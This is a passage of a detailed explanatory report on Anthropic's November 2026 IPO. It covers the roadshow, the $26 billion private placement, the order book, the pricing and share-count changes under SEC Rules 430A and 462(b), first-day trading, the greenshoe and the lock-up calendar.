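| Without the over-allotment option | $69.3 billion | $64.4 billion | $75 billion |
| With the full option | $79.7 billion | $74.0 billion | $86.2 billion |

Both versions fall short of SpaceX's offering if the option is counted for both companies or for neither. With the private placement added, both exceed even SpaceX's larger total. The revision changes the ranking only if the option is counted for Anthropic but not for SpaceX, in which case Anthropic's total drops from just above $75 billion to just below it. Someone at the company or a bank may have made that comparison, but it would be a strange reason to shrink the offer.

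The sale that followed also counts against the theory. Nine days after withdrawing the first version, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion before any over-allotment, more than the $75 billion SpaceX initially raised.

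## The roadshow and the pricing, November 10 to 18

Anthropic opened its roadshow with a price range of $70 to $78 a share, five days after Reuters reported investors' doubts about a November listing. On November 18 it set the price at $83 and increased the offer by 155 million shares.

### The offer to the public

In its launch notice, Anthropic announced an offering of 825,000,000 shares of Class A common stock, which carry one vote each. The company offered 801,351,354 of them and existing shareholders offered the other 23,648,646. At the top of the range, the sale would have raised $64.35 billion, of which $62.5 billion would have gone to Anthropic and $1.84 billion to the shareholders. The underwriters would also have a 30-day option to buy another 123,750,000 shares from Anthropic to cover over-allotments.

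The selling shareholders were Anthropic's seven co-founders, who planned to sell $1.75 billion of stock, as Dina reported on November 12. At $74, the middle of the price range, $250 million buys 3,378,378 whole shares, and seven times that is 23,648,646, exactly the number the selling shareholders offered. Each founder therefore almost certainly planned to sell $250 million of stock, with none of the total coming from early investors or employees.

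At $78 a share, Anthropic would be worth about $1.4 trillion on a fully diluted basis. Investors had expected $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion when the company filed publicly two weeks earlier. The fall in AI stocks explains part of the difference, but the low range may also have been a tactic. Some companies start with conservative terms because they expect strong demand to push up the price, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). On the first day of the roadshow, the Financial Times reported that bankers were already preparing to raise the valuation to $1.5 trillion or more. They had hardly any orders by then, so they had probably hoped for a higher price when they chose the range.

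### The private placement

Anthropic also agreed to sell $26 billion of shares directly to seven technology companies at the IPO price. In its closing notice, Anthropic names them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion, AMD about $2.5 billion, and the other five the remaining $13.5 billion or so.

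These companies bought Class N shares, while the public bought Class A. According to the prospectus Anthropic filed on November 10, Class N shares carry no vote unless the law requires one, and generally convert into Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer. The two classes are otherwise the same. Most Class N holders are business partners.

The buyers committed a fixed $26 billion, so the number of shares they received depended on the price. The money would have bought 371 million shares at $70 and 333 million at $78. At the IPO price of $83, it bought 313,253,007. That is five fewer than $26 billion divided by $83, which is consistent with seven separate purchases, each rounded down to a whole share. A higher IPO price therefore didn't raise more money from Anthropic's partners, but it meant Anthropic gave up a smaller stake.

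#### Why it ran beside the IPO

Anthropic's notices give no reason for the separate sale, but its terms suggest several. At least one buyer, AMD, had promised to invest months earlier. On July 22, it announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which would buy up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AMD Says Will Invest up to $5 Bn in Anthropic* (2026). AMD's $2.5 billion purchase counts toward that pledge, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026). By investing at the time of the IPO, AMD could pay a price that thousands of other investors had helped to set, so the two companies did not have to negotiate one.

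The separate sale also kept the partners from gaining votes. Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI, would have received voting Class A stock if they had bought shares in the IPO. This makes little practical difference, because a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

Securities law allowed the arrangement. A company does not have to register a sale to a few sophisticated buyers if it does not find them through public advertising. An IPO roadshow is public, so a company that runs both sales at once needs to have known the private buyers beforehand. Anthropic could easily show this for AMD, and it already relied on Nvidia and Google for computing power. Buyers in a private placement usually have to hold their shares for at least six months before they can resell them freely.

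The $26 billion placement let Anthropic and its founders raise up to $90.4 billion while seeking only $64.4 billion of it from the public, which was useful just after a sharp fall in AI stocks. The placement was less useful as evidence that the price was fair, because several of the buyers sell chips or computing power to Anthropic. They have a commercial reason to keep it well funded, and some of the money will return to them as revenue.

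The seven companies invested through the placement, separately from the IPO, so reports that they were investing "in the IPO" were not quite right. Nor were reports that called them "cornerstone investors", a term that usually means investors who commit in advance to buy shares in the IPO itself. The distinction matters when comparing the IPO's size with others. The $107.3 billion reported in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes the placement, while the IPO alone raised $81.3 billion before any over-allotment.

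### Seven business days

The roadshow lasted seven business days, including pricing day, but the underwriters stopped taking orders after the sixth. *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* (Dina, 2026) gathers the figures that Bloomberg and Reuters obtained from unnamed people familiar with the sale. The table compares orders with the 825 million shares first offered.

| Date | Orders compared with the offer | Events |
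| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday, November 10 | About 2 times | Anthropic files its terms and opens the roadshow |
| Wednesday, November 11 | Several times | Veterans Day: the SEC is closed, but the stock market is open |
| Thursday, November 12 | About 6 times | Bankers warn new investors to expect small allocations |
| Friday, November 13 | No new figure | Planned livestream with Dario Amodei and Jamie Dimon |
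| Sunday, November 15 | Close to 7 times | Bloomberg reports stronger demand than for SpaceX at the same stage |
| Monday, November 16 | No new figure | Last full day for orders |
| Tuesday, November 17 | Several single orders of $10 billion or more | Anthropic files Amendment No. 3; the book closes at 4 p.m.; Nvidia reports its results |
| Wednesday, November 18 | Nearly $500 billion in total | Pricing and effectiveness |

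#### The video and the livestream

In the roadshow video, Amodei said "we can create an age of miracles" if the industry does this right. He also said Anthropic had to address the risks of its technology very carefully while building a viable business, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, which relays a CNBC report.

Companies often publish such a video to avoid a filing requirement. A company going public normally has to file a recorded roadshow with the SEC unless it lets anyone watch at least one version without restriction. Individual investors, who do not get private meetings with the executives, can then see much the same presentation as a fund manager.

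Amodei was also due to appear with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, in a livestream from New York around lunchtime on Friday, November 13. Bloomberg reported the plan, citing one person familiar with it, and Anthropic and JPMorgan declined to comment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Terms Undecided; Bloomberg Reports Amodei-Dimon Livestream* (2026). JPMorgan, one of the underwriters, coordinated the promotion and allocation of shares to individuals in the United States, so the livestream was probably meant mainly for those investors.

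Once a company has publicly filed its registration statement, it may make offers orally, but a written offer generally has to meet the SEC's requirements for a prospectus. Under SEC rules, a live broadcast to a live audience is oral and a recording is written. In the live format, Amodei could therefore answer Dimon's questions without first putting the answers in a document, though investors could still sue over anything misleading.

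#### Who could expect shares

On Wednesday, Bloomberg attributed the early demand to large "anchor-size" orders. By Thursday, bankers were telling prospective investors that Anthropic would give priority to its existing backers and that some newcomers would get fewer shares than they expected. A company may prefer investors it knows because it hopes they will hold the stock longer. The warning gave newcomers a reason to order more shares than they wanted.

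Bloomberg reported on November 13 that the banks had rejected orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly because of ITAR, the US rules that restrict the export of defense technology. Some of these investors were looking for other ways to invest, including through a trust in the British Virgin Islands.

A market in resold allocations had opened on the first day. The brokerage firm JonesTrading was offering a block of up to $500 million of IPO shares for a fee of 3% to 5% on top of the IPO price. A seller could collect the fee and avoid the risk that the shares would fall when trading began. The buyer took a different risk, because Anthropic says it does not recognize transfers it has not approved. But the offer suggests that some investors would pay more than the IPO price before anyone knew what it would be.

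#### Shocks during the week

Nvidia's board replaced its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the week the roadshow began. This mattered to Anthropic because Nvidia was both a main supplier and the largest known buyer in the private placement. The Straits Times contrasts the rush for Anthropic's shares with investors' retreat from Nvidia. Some investors may have moved money from Nvidia to Anthropic, but there are no figures to confirm it.

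Nvidia was also due to report its first results without Huang on Tuesday, November 17. It usually publishes results after the stock market closes at 4 p.m., and Anthropic's order book closed at 4 p.m. that day. Investors therefore probably had to place their orders before they saw the results, while Anthropic and its banks could consider the results when setting the price. Investors could still withdraw their orders, which limited this disadvantage.

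Investors also feared that higher interest rates would make debt unaffordable for some data center developers and for "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that by November 18 the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on Nasdaq, was 13% below its early October peak. AI stocks had not recovered from their fall on November 5, so a better market cannot explain the strong demand for Anthropic's shares.

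### Orders from individual investors

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individuals, after considering roughly 15% to 20%. Large U.S. IPOs usually reserve less. On the final terms, 20% came to 196 million shares worth $16.3 billion, more than most companies raise from all their investors.

Individuals applied through brokers because they could not place orders directly with the lead underwriters. The offer extended beyond the United States to Australia, Japan and several European countries. Euronews' *Anthropic’s IPO price is due today. What should investors know?* (2026) mentions participating brokers in France and Germany.

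In such an offering, customers usually tell their broker how many shares they want and sometimes the highest price they will pay. The broker passes the total of its customers' requests to the underwriters, then divides the shares it receives among the customers, either in proportion to their requests or by a rule of its own. Like the institutions' orders, these requests are not binding, and customers can withdraw them until the registration statement takes effect. Brokers often ask customers to confirm their requests if the price is set outside the published range, as it was here.

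These orders helped Anthropic through their size, and also because an individual asking for 50 shares can only accept the price or decline. A fund manager with a $10 billion order can bargain over it, as investors had tried to do through the press in early November.

### What the order book was worth

By the end, investors had ordered nearly $500 billion of stock, according to *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026). At $83 a share, that is about six billion shares, or a little over seven times the original offer and six times the larger one.

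Ehsan calls the orders nonbinding and padded. A fund that wants $1 billion of stock and expects to receive a sixth of its order will ask for $6 billion. If many funds do this, the reported demand rises, each fund expects an even smaller part of its order, and the next orders are larger still. Reports that the book was six times covered, together with the bankers' warnings about small allocations, would have encouraged this padding.

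One person familiar with the sale told Bloomberg that the only comparable deal was the 2020 IPO of Snowflake, a data software company whose shares rose 112% on their first day. The comparison implies strong demand for Anthropic's shares, but Snowflake's first-day rise also shows how much money a company can fail to raise by pricing too low. Snowflake had far fewer shares to sell than Anthropic, since its IPO raised only about $3.4 billion.

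The oversubscription multiple is therefore a poor measure of how many shares investors wanted. It is better evidence that the banks could raise the price and still sell the whole offer, because even if investors did not want five-sixths of the shares they ordered, the remaining orders would have covered the enlarged offer.

#### Why demand recovered

In the first week of November, some potential investors wanted a valuation of about $1 trillion. Ten days later, investors had placed orders for almost seven times the shares on offer, at a valuation that was much higher unless the $1 trillion figure counted only outstanding shares.

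This was probably partly because they had been bargaining and were willing to buy without a discount once they saw others placing orders.

The November 10 filing also included the awaited October figure of $81 billion in annualized revenue, up $10 billion from the end of September. Growth had picked up again after averaging only about $3 billion a month in August and September, based on Bloomberg's figure of $65 billion for the end of July.

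There are two reasons for caution. Anthropic annualizes its usage-based fees from the last 28 days, so a few busy weeks can raise the figure considerably. The company also tightened enforcement of its usage rules in August and September, after finding that customers who broke its rules or commercial terms had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic expected the stricter enforcement to slow growth, and it may have done so in those months, making October look better by comparison.

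The same filing listed $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, together almost twice the $69.8 billion in computing and infrastructure commitments due within a year. This weakened the argument that Anthropic had to accept a low price because it needed cash.

### Setting the price

By Tuesday morning, Anthropic was guiding investors toward the top of the range or above it, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders, Pricing at Top of Range* (2026). The company had also considered a price well above $80. Traders on the Liquid platform were valuing it at $1.7 trillion that day, or about $95 a share on the fully diluted count.

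The underwriters closed the book that afternoon and had a day to sort the orders and recommend a price. Bloomberg first reported the price, $83, on Wednesday, and Anthropic confirmed it in a notice that evening. The SEC had declared the registration statement effective the same day, so the underwriters could accept orders.

| | November 10, at the top of the range | November 18 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
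| Price per share | $78 | $83 | +6.4% |
| Shares from Anthropic | 801,351,354 | 956,351,354 | +19.3% |
| Shares from the co-founders | 23,648,646 | 23,648,646 | None |
| Total shares | 825,000,000 | 980,000,000 | +18.8% |
| Proceeds for Anthropic, before fees | $62.51 billion | $79.38 billion | +27.0% |
| Proceeds for the co-founders, before fees | $1.84 billion | $1.96 billion | +6.4% |
| Total raised | $64.35 billion | $81.34 billion | +26.4% |
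| Over-allotment option | 123,750,000 shares | 147,000,000 shares | +18.8% |

The sale raised $17 billion more than the original 825 million shares would have raised at the top of the price range. About 71% of the increase, or $12.1 billion, came from selling 155 million more shares, counted at the old maximum price. Charging $5 more than that price added $4.1 billion on the original shares and $0.8 billion on the extra ones.

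All the added shares came from Anthropic. Each co-founder sold the number planned on November 10 and received about $280 million before fees, $30 million more than the original target.

#### Why not a higher price?

Anthropic would have had to charge about $98.60 a share to raise the same $81.3 billion from 825 million shares. That might have been possible, since investors had ordered six or seven times as many shares as were on offer, but much of that demand was padding, and some of the real demand would have disappeared at a price 26% above the range.

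Some professional investors already found the shares expensive. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quotes Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the British wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, who thought the valuation too high given how little anyone knew about the market's size or Anthropic's ability to defend its position. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher advised people to think twice about buying in the IPO or right after it, because better opportunities often come later.

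Selling more shares raised the extra money with little dilution, since the 155 million shares were only about 1.2% of the shares outstanding after the offering. It also let the banks fill a larger part of each order, while the moderate price left investors some hope of a first-day gain. The $83 price was still 12% above the middle of the range and higher than the $80 maximum in the draft that Anthropic had withdrawn on November 9.

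#### The reports of $68.5 billion

Several early reports gave a much lower total. The Milwaukee Sun, following CNBC, put it at about $68.5 billion, which is $83 times the original 825 million shares. The journalists had learned the new price from their sources but not the new number of shares.

In an article that evening, Dina wrote "at least $68bn" because Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic was selling more shares than planned, but the exact number was missing. The 155 million added shares, at $83 each, account for the $12.9 billion difference between $68.5 billion and the correct figure.

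### How the offer could grow on the last day

The prospectus filed on Tuesday still offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. On Wednesday the sale grew by 26% in dollar terms. Two SEC rules allowed the increase without another round of review.

Rule 430A, which had let Anthropic leave the price blank, also allows a price outside the published range. The combined change in price and in the number of registered shares sold can't exceed 20% of the maximum amount the company has registered. Anthropic's price was 6.4% above the top of its range, well within the limit.

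This rule does not let a company sell shares it has not registered. Anthropic had probably registered 948.75 million, enough for the original offer and its over-allotment option. It now needed 1,127 million, because both the offer and the option had grown.

It registered the rest in the second statement it filed that day, under Rule 462(b). Such a statement is short and refers to the first for nearly everything. The SEC's staff do not review it before it takes effect, but the company must file it before the underwriters confirm any sales. EDGAR accepts these filings until 10 p.m. New York time instead of the usual 5:30 p.m., so a company that sets its price in the evening can still file that night.

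Rule 462(b) separately limits the value of the added shares, at their offering price, to 20% of the maximum amount in the first registration statement. Companies commonly calculate that maximum by including the option shares and valuing all the shares at the top of the price range. The calculations below assume Anthropic did the same.

| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Shares in the first statement | 948.75 million |
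| Their value at $78 | $74.0025 billion |
| 20% of that value | $14.8005 billion |
| Added shares, including the larger option | 178.25 million |
| Their value at $83 | $14.7948 billion |

The added shares came within $6 million of the limit. If Anthropic had put one million more shares into the main offer, with the usual 15% option on top, it would have gone over. The company and its banks therefore probably settled on $83 first, then chose the largest round number of shares that Rule 462(b) allowed at that price.

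Anthropic could have made the offer even larger by amending the main registration statement before it took effect. But the SEC's staff would have had to accept the amendment on Wednesday, and the underwriters would probably have had to send investors a new preliminary prospectus before accepting their orders. That could have delayed the first trade, which Anthropic had scheduled for the next morning.

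## The first trade, the closing and the dates that followed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday, November 19. They opened at $111.50, which was 34% above the $83 IPO price, and ended the day at $97.17. The sale closed on Friday morning. Over the next two weeks the price fell below $83 and then climbed to a record $123.18 on December 3.

### The opening auction

Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, rang Nasdaq's opening bell that Thursday alongside key employees (Dina, 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*). All seven co-founders appear in the photograph of the ceremony published by Scripps News (2026). The market opened at 9:30 a.m., but Anthropic's shares did not start trading until about two hours later.

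A new stock has no earlier market price, so Nasdaq sets its opening price in a separate auction. Brokers send orders from early in the morning, and Nasdaq collects them without executing any. Then, for at least ten minutes, it publishes the price at which the auction would settle and the number of shares that would be left unmatched. Investors can change their orders in response. When the lead bank is ready, Nasdaq executes the matching orders all at once, at the price at which the most shares can trade.

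The invented numbers below show how this works.

| Possible price | Shares buyers would take | Shares holders would sell | Shares that could trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $110.00 | 160 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| $111.50 | 135 million | 130 million | 130 million |
| $113.00 | 105 million | 150 million | 105 million |

In this example the auction price is $111.50. Everyone whose order is matched trades at that price, including a buyer who was willing to pay $113.

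The lead bank had good reasons to wait before opening trading. According to Financer's guide to the IPO, Anthropic's website had told applicants that they would learn their allocations on the first day of trading. Only then could they decide whether to buy more in the auction or sell. If the bank had opened trading before most of these orders arrived, a few large ones could have pushed the first price far from where the stock would soon trade.

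The first trade was probably at about 11:45 a.m. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that the price fell close to $97 within about 30 minutes of the opening trade, and Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed it at $96 at 12:17 p.m.

### The first day of trading

Before the auction, traders in derivatives and unofficial markets had expected a gain of 25% to 27%. The stock opened higher than that and briefly reached $115.10, then fell about $19 within roughly the first half-hour. It closed near that lower price.

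Trading was heaviest at the start. About $15 billion of stock changed hands in the first minute, roughly twice as much as in SpaceX's debut in June, according to EconoTimes. At $111.50, that is about 135 million shares, most of which probably traded in the auction. MarketWatch put the full day's volume at 857 million shares, about 87% of the 980 million in the base offering.

SpaceX's shares, by contrast, rose after the opening on their first day. They opened 11% above their IPO price and closed 19% above it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their IPO price, but anyone who had bought in the opening auction was down 13% by the close. The price slipped further after hours, to $92.60.

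The Nasdaq Composite also reversed during the day, from a gain of 1.5% just after 9:30 to a loss of 2.3% at the close. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) cites a Guardian report that attributed the fall to worries about the outlook for AI. Some investors may also have sold other technology stocks to pay for Anthropic's, but no trading data confirm that.

Anthropic's own value fell much less that day than the headlines suggested. Constantin reported a valuation of more than $2 trillion at the opening, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave $1.3 trillion at the close. The higher figure fits the fully diluted count of about 18 billion shares, and the lower one fits the 13.4 billion shares outstanding. On outstanding shares alone, the value fell from about $1.49 trillion to $1.30 trillion.

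#### Did Anthropic sell too cheaply?

At Thursday's closing price, the shares Anthropic sold in the IPO were worth $15.6 billion more than investors had paid for them. This difference is the usual measure of what a company gives up by pricing too low, but it depends heavily on the day used. At the following week's low, the same shares were worth about $10 billion less than investors had paid.

A 17% rise is also small next to Snowflake's 112%, a precedent that one person familiar with the sale had mentioned during the roadshow. Given how quickly the stock fell afterward, $83 looks like a reasonable price for a sale of this size, and Anthropic probably could not have sold 980 million shares at anything near $111.50.

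### Closing on November 20

Investors who bought in the IPO did not legally receive their shares until it closed on Friday, but many sold some of them on Thursday, the first day of trading. They could do this because U.S. stock trades ordinarily settle one business day later, so shares sold on Thursday were due on Friday. If the IPO had closed later, those sellers would have owed shares they did not yet have.

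The offering closed on time. Before the market opened on Friday, Anthropic posted a notice confirming that the offering and the $26 billion private placement had closed and that the over-allotment option had been exercised in full.

| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount before fees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sold by Anthropic in the base offering | 956,351,354 | $79.38 billion |
| Sold by the co-founders | 23,648,646 | $1.96 billion |
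| Over-allotment option, sold by Anthropic | 147,000,000 | $12.20 billion |
| Private placement of Class N shares | 313,253,007 | $26.00 billion |
| Total | 1,440,253,007 | $119.54 billion |

The IPO alone raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic. Counting the option for both companies, it was about $7 billion larger than SpaceX's.

#### An option used in two days

The underwriters had 30 days, from November 18 to December 18, to decide whether to buy the extra 147 million shares. They must have decided by Thursday evening or very early on Friday, after one day of trading.

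On Thursday's prices the choice was easy, since the same shares cost about $97 in the market.

But the banks could also have waited another four weeks and bought the shares in the market if the price fell below $83. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) pointed out on Friday that using the whole option ended this possible source of demand. ("Greenshoe" is the banks' nickname for the over-allotment option.)

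That mattered within days, when the stock dropped below the IPO price. Purchases of up to 147 million shares might have slowed the fall but probably wouldn't have stopped it, since that is only about a sixth of the first day's volume. The early decision brought Anthropic $12.2 billion before fees, none of which it would have received if the banks had bought the shares in the market instead.

### The share price up to December 3

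| Date | Price | Compared with $83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| November 20, close | $88.30 | +6% |
| Week of November 23, low | $73.85 | −11% |
| November 27, close | About $91.85 | +11% |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| December 3, high | $123.18 | +48% |

The low and the November 30 close come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), which collects reports from several outlets. The stock rose 15.9% that Monday, so the previous close, on Friday, November 27, was about $91.85.

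CNBC, as cited by AiSeek, reported that the stock rose at least 10% on Monday for the second session in a row. If that is right, it closed at about $83.50 or less on Wednesday, November 25. IPO investors would have gone into Thanksgiving with almost no profit, and possibly a small loss, although the company had met its goal of listing before the holiday.

Thin trading in Friday's shortened session may have exaggerated that day's jump, but it can't explain the whole recovery, because the stock rose even more in Monday's full session.

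The rise continued into December. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) described the gain up to December 2, and the stock set its record the next day. *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $119.68 as the December 3 close, but the article appeared at 1:01 p.m. New York time, three hours before the market closed, so the figure is more likely a midday price.

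A buyer in the opening auction was down about a third on paper at the low but ahead by December 3. Anthropic published no new results in those two weeks. Explanations for the swings, such as the general retreat from technology stocks or the debate about slowing AI development, are hard to test over so short a period.

### The calendar after the IPO

The final prospectus is dated November 18, the day the registration statement took effect. Most of the later dates are counted from that day. The table shows the status of each as of Sunday, December 6, 2026.

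| Event | Date | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff may sell up to 10% of their holdings | November 19, 2026 | Passed |
| Closing | November 20 | Passed |
| Minimum silence for underwriters' analysts ends | November 28–29 | Passed |
| Likely entry into the Nasdaq 100 | Around December 11 | Ahead |
| Prospectus-delivery period ends | December 13 | Ahead |
| Underwriters' analysts likely to start coverage | December 14 | Ahead |
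| Lock-up release of up to 303 million shares | December 15 | Ahead |
| SEC may begin releasing its comment letters | December 17 | Ahead |
| Over-allotment option expires | December 18 | Used in full by November 20 |
| Lock-up release of up to 303 million shares | January 5, 2027 | Ahead |
| Lock-up release of up to 353 million shares | January 19 | Ahead |
| Lock-up release of up to 353 million shares | February 2 | Ahead |
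| Results for 2026 | No later than March 31 | Ahead |
| Lock-up release of about 1.7 billion shares | Second full trading day after those results | Ahead |
| First quarterly report | No later than May 17 | Ahead |

#### The prospectus and the analysts

For 25 days after a new stock's offering begins, SEC Rule 174 may require dealers who sell it to give buyers the prospectus, even if the shares come from another investor. For Anthropic, this period ends on December 13. Dealers can usually rely on the copy on EDGAR, but the company still has to correct the prospectus if something important changes while dealers are using it.

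The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, bars the banks in an IPO from publishing their analysts' research on the company for at least ten days, because a bank that has just sold a stock has an interest in praising it. That minimum ended over the weekend after Thanksgiving, but large banks customarily wait 25 days, a habit that comes from the prospectus rule. Since December 13 is a Sunday, their first reports on Anthropic will probably appear on Monday, December 14.

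The investment bank Needham did not have to wait under the FINRA restriction because it is not among the 22 underwriters that Anthropic named in its closing notice. Dina reported that Needham had already rated the stock a buy by the first morning of trading, with a price target of $150. Bloomberg's data showed five buy ratings with an average target of about $116. If Needham's was one of the five, the other four averaged about $107.50.

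By December 3 the stock had passed the average price target. The 22 banks, which have many of the largest research departments on Wall Street, have not yet published their targets. Their reports could move the price, but the effect should be limited because investors will expect them to be favorable.

#### Index funds

*IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, mentions that Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100 could lift the shares further. Index funds buy a stock when it joins the index they copy, whatever the price.

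Nasdaq introduced a fast-entry rule in 2026 that shortened the wait for new companies. A newly listed company can now join the index after 15 trading days if it would rank among the 40 largest members, and Anthropic is easily large enough. Counting from November 19 and leaving out Thanksgiving, the fifteenth trading day is December 10, so the stock would enter around December 11. If Nasdaq did not use the rule, Anthropic could join in the index's regular annual revision, which takes effect on December 21. Axios had noted in June that investors would first see the new index rules applied to SpaceX.

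Other investors also know these dates and can buy before the funds do, so the early December price may already include some of the effect.

Anthropic will probably take much longer to join the S&P 500. The index's committee has traditionally required about a year of trading, a profit in the latest quarter and a profit over the last four quarters combined. Under those criteria, Anthropic could join in November 2027 at the earliest. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge, according to Stan. Those losses would be dropping out of the four-quarter total by then, but the company would still need to be profitable.

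#### The lock-up

Anthropic spread its lock-up releases over more than a year, starting with the first day of trading. The customary 180-day lock-up would have ended on May 17, 2027.

On November 19, current and former employees and consultants, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares. That cap was 10% of the group's combined holdings under lock-up, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The group therefore held about 3.15 billion shares and rights to shares. At Thursday's closing price, the 315 million shares were worth about $30.6 billion.

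It is unclear how many of the 315 million shares the group sold. The day's volume of 857 million shares was large enough to include all of them, but MarketWatch notes that the total does not identify the sellers. Directors and senior officers have to report their trades to the SEC within two business days, but ordinary employees, who make up most of the group, do not.

The early release helped staff who needed cash, for instance to pay tax on their shares. It also put more stock on the market on a day when demand was high. Without those shares, the opening price might have been higher and the fall afterward steeper.

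The next four releases fall 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus date, all on Tuesdays. They cover both Class A and Class N shares, so business partners as well as ordinary investors can sell. By February 2, holders will be free to sell about 2.75 billion shares, including the 1.127 billion sold in the IPO.

The release on December 15 comes one day after the banks' research is likely to start. Anthropic and its underwriters may have planned this, since new research tends to bring in buyers. At $119.68 a share, the 303 million shares would be worth about $36 billion.

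Each of these figures is a maximum, because holders may keep their shares after the lock-up ends, and securities law can still restrict sales. For example, the seven companies in the private placement generally can't resell their new shares freely until about May 20, 2027. A prospectus still warns investors about future sales because even the possibility of large sales can lower the price, as the model wording in Cooley's *Shares Eligible for Future Sale* shows.

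Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, argues that the growing supply could push the stock down for months. The lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares in all, including those that holders would get from options, stock units and convertible notes. The releases through the one after the 2026 results account for only about a fifth of that total. Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, warned on Bloomberg Television that lock-up expirations could contribute to a wider market correction.

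The argument has some merit, but the schedule has been public since before the roadshow ended, so investors could account for it when deciding what to pay. The price swings so far don't show whether the argument is right, because no scheduled release took place between November 20 and December 3, when the stock both fell below its IPO price and reached a record. The argument can't be properly tested until December 15.

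#### The SEC's letters

The SEC's wait of 20 business days, not counting Thanksgiving, ends on Thursday, December 17. The SEC doesn't have to release everything that day, so the letters could appear later or in batches. They may help explain the September delays.

#### The first results

Anthropic does not have to file a separate report for the third quarter of 2026. A newly public company's first quarterly report covers the quarter after the latest one in its registration statement, and Anthropic added its third-quarter accounts to that statement on November 2. Companies report the fourth quarter as part of their annual accounts, so Anthropic's first regular report will be its annual report for 2026.

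Anthropic has 90 days after the end of the year, until March 31, 2027, to file its annual report. The largest established companies have 60 days, but Anthropic does not yet count as an accelerated filer, as the cover of its last amendment before pricing shows. Its report for the first quarter of 2027 is due 45 days after that quarter ends. That deadline falls on Saturday, May 15, so it moves to Monday, May 17.

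Companies usually announce their results before these deadlines. Anthropic's choice of date will also determine when about 1.7 billion more shares leave the lock-up, because they are released on the second full trading day after it publishes its 2026 results. If it published after the market closed on Tuesday, February 23, holders could sell from Thursday, February 25. If it waited until March 31, they could sell from April 2 at the latest.

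Because the release is tied to the results, employees and early investors sell only after the public has seen the same figures. The timing also puts the largest scheduled increase in supply so far in a week when investors will already be reassessing the company. Further releases follow at intervals of roughly two weeks after each set of results, until all the locked-up shares are free.
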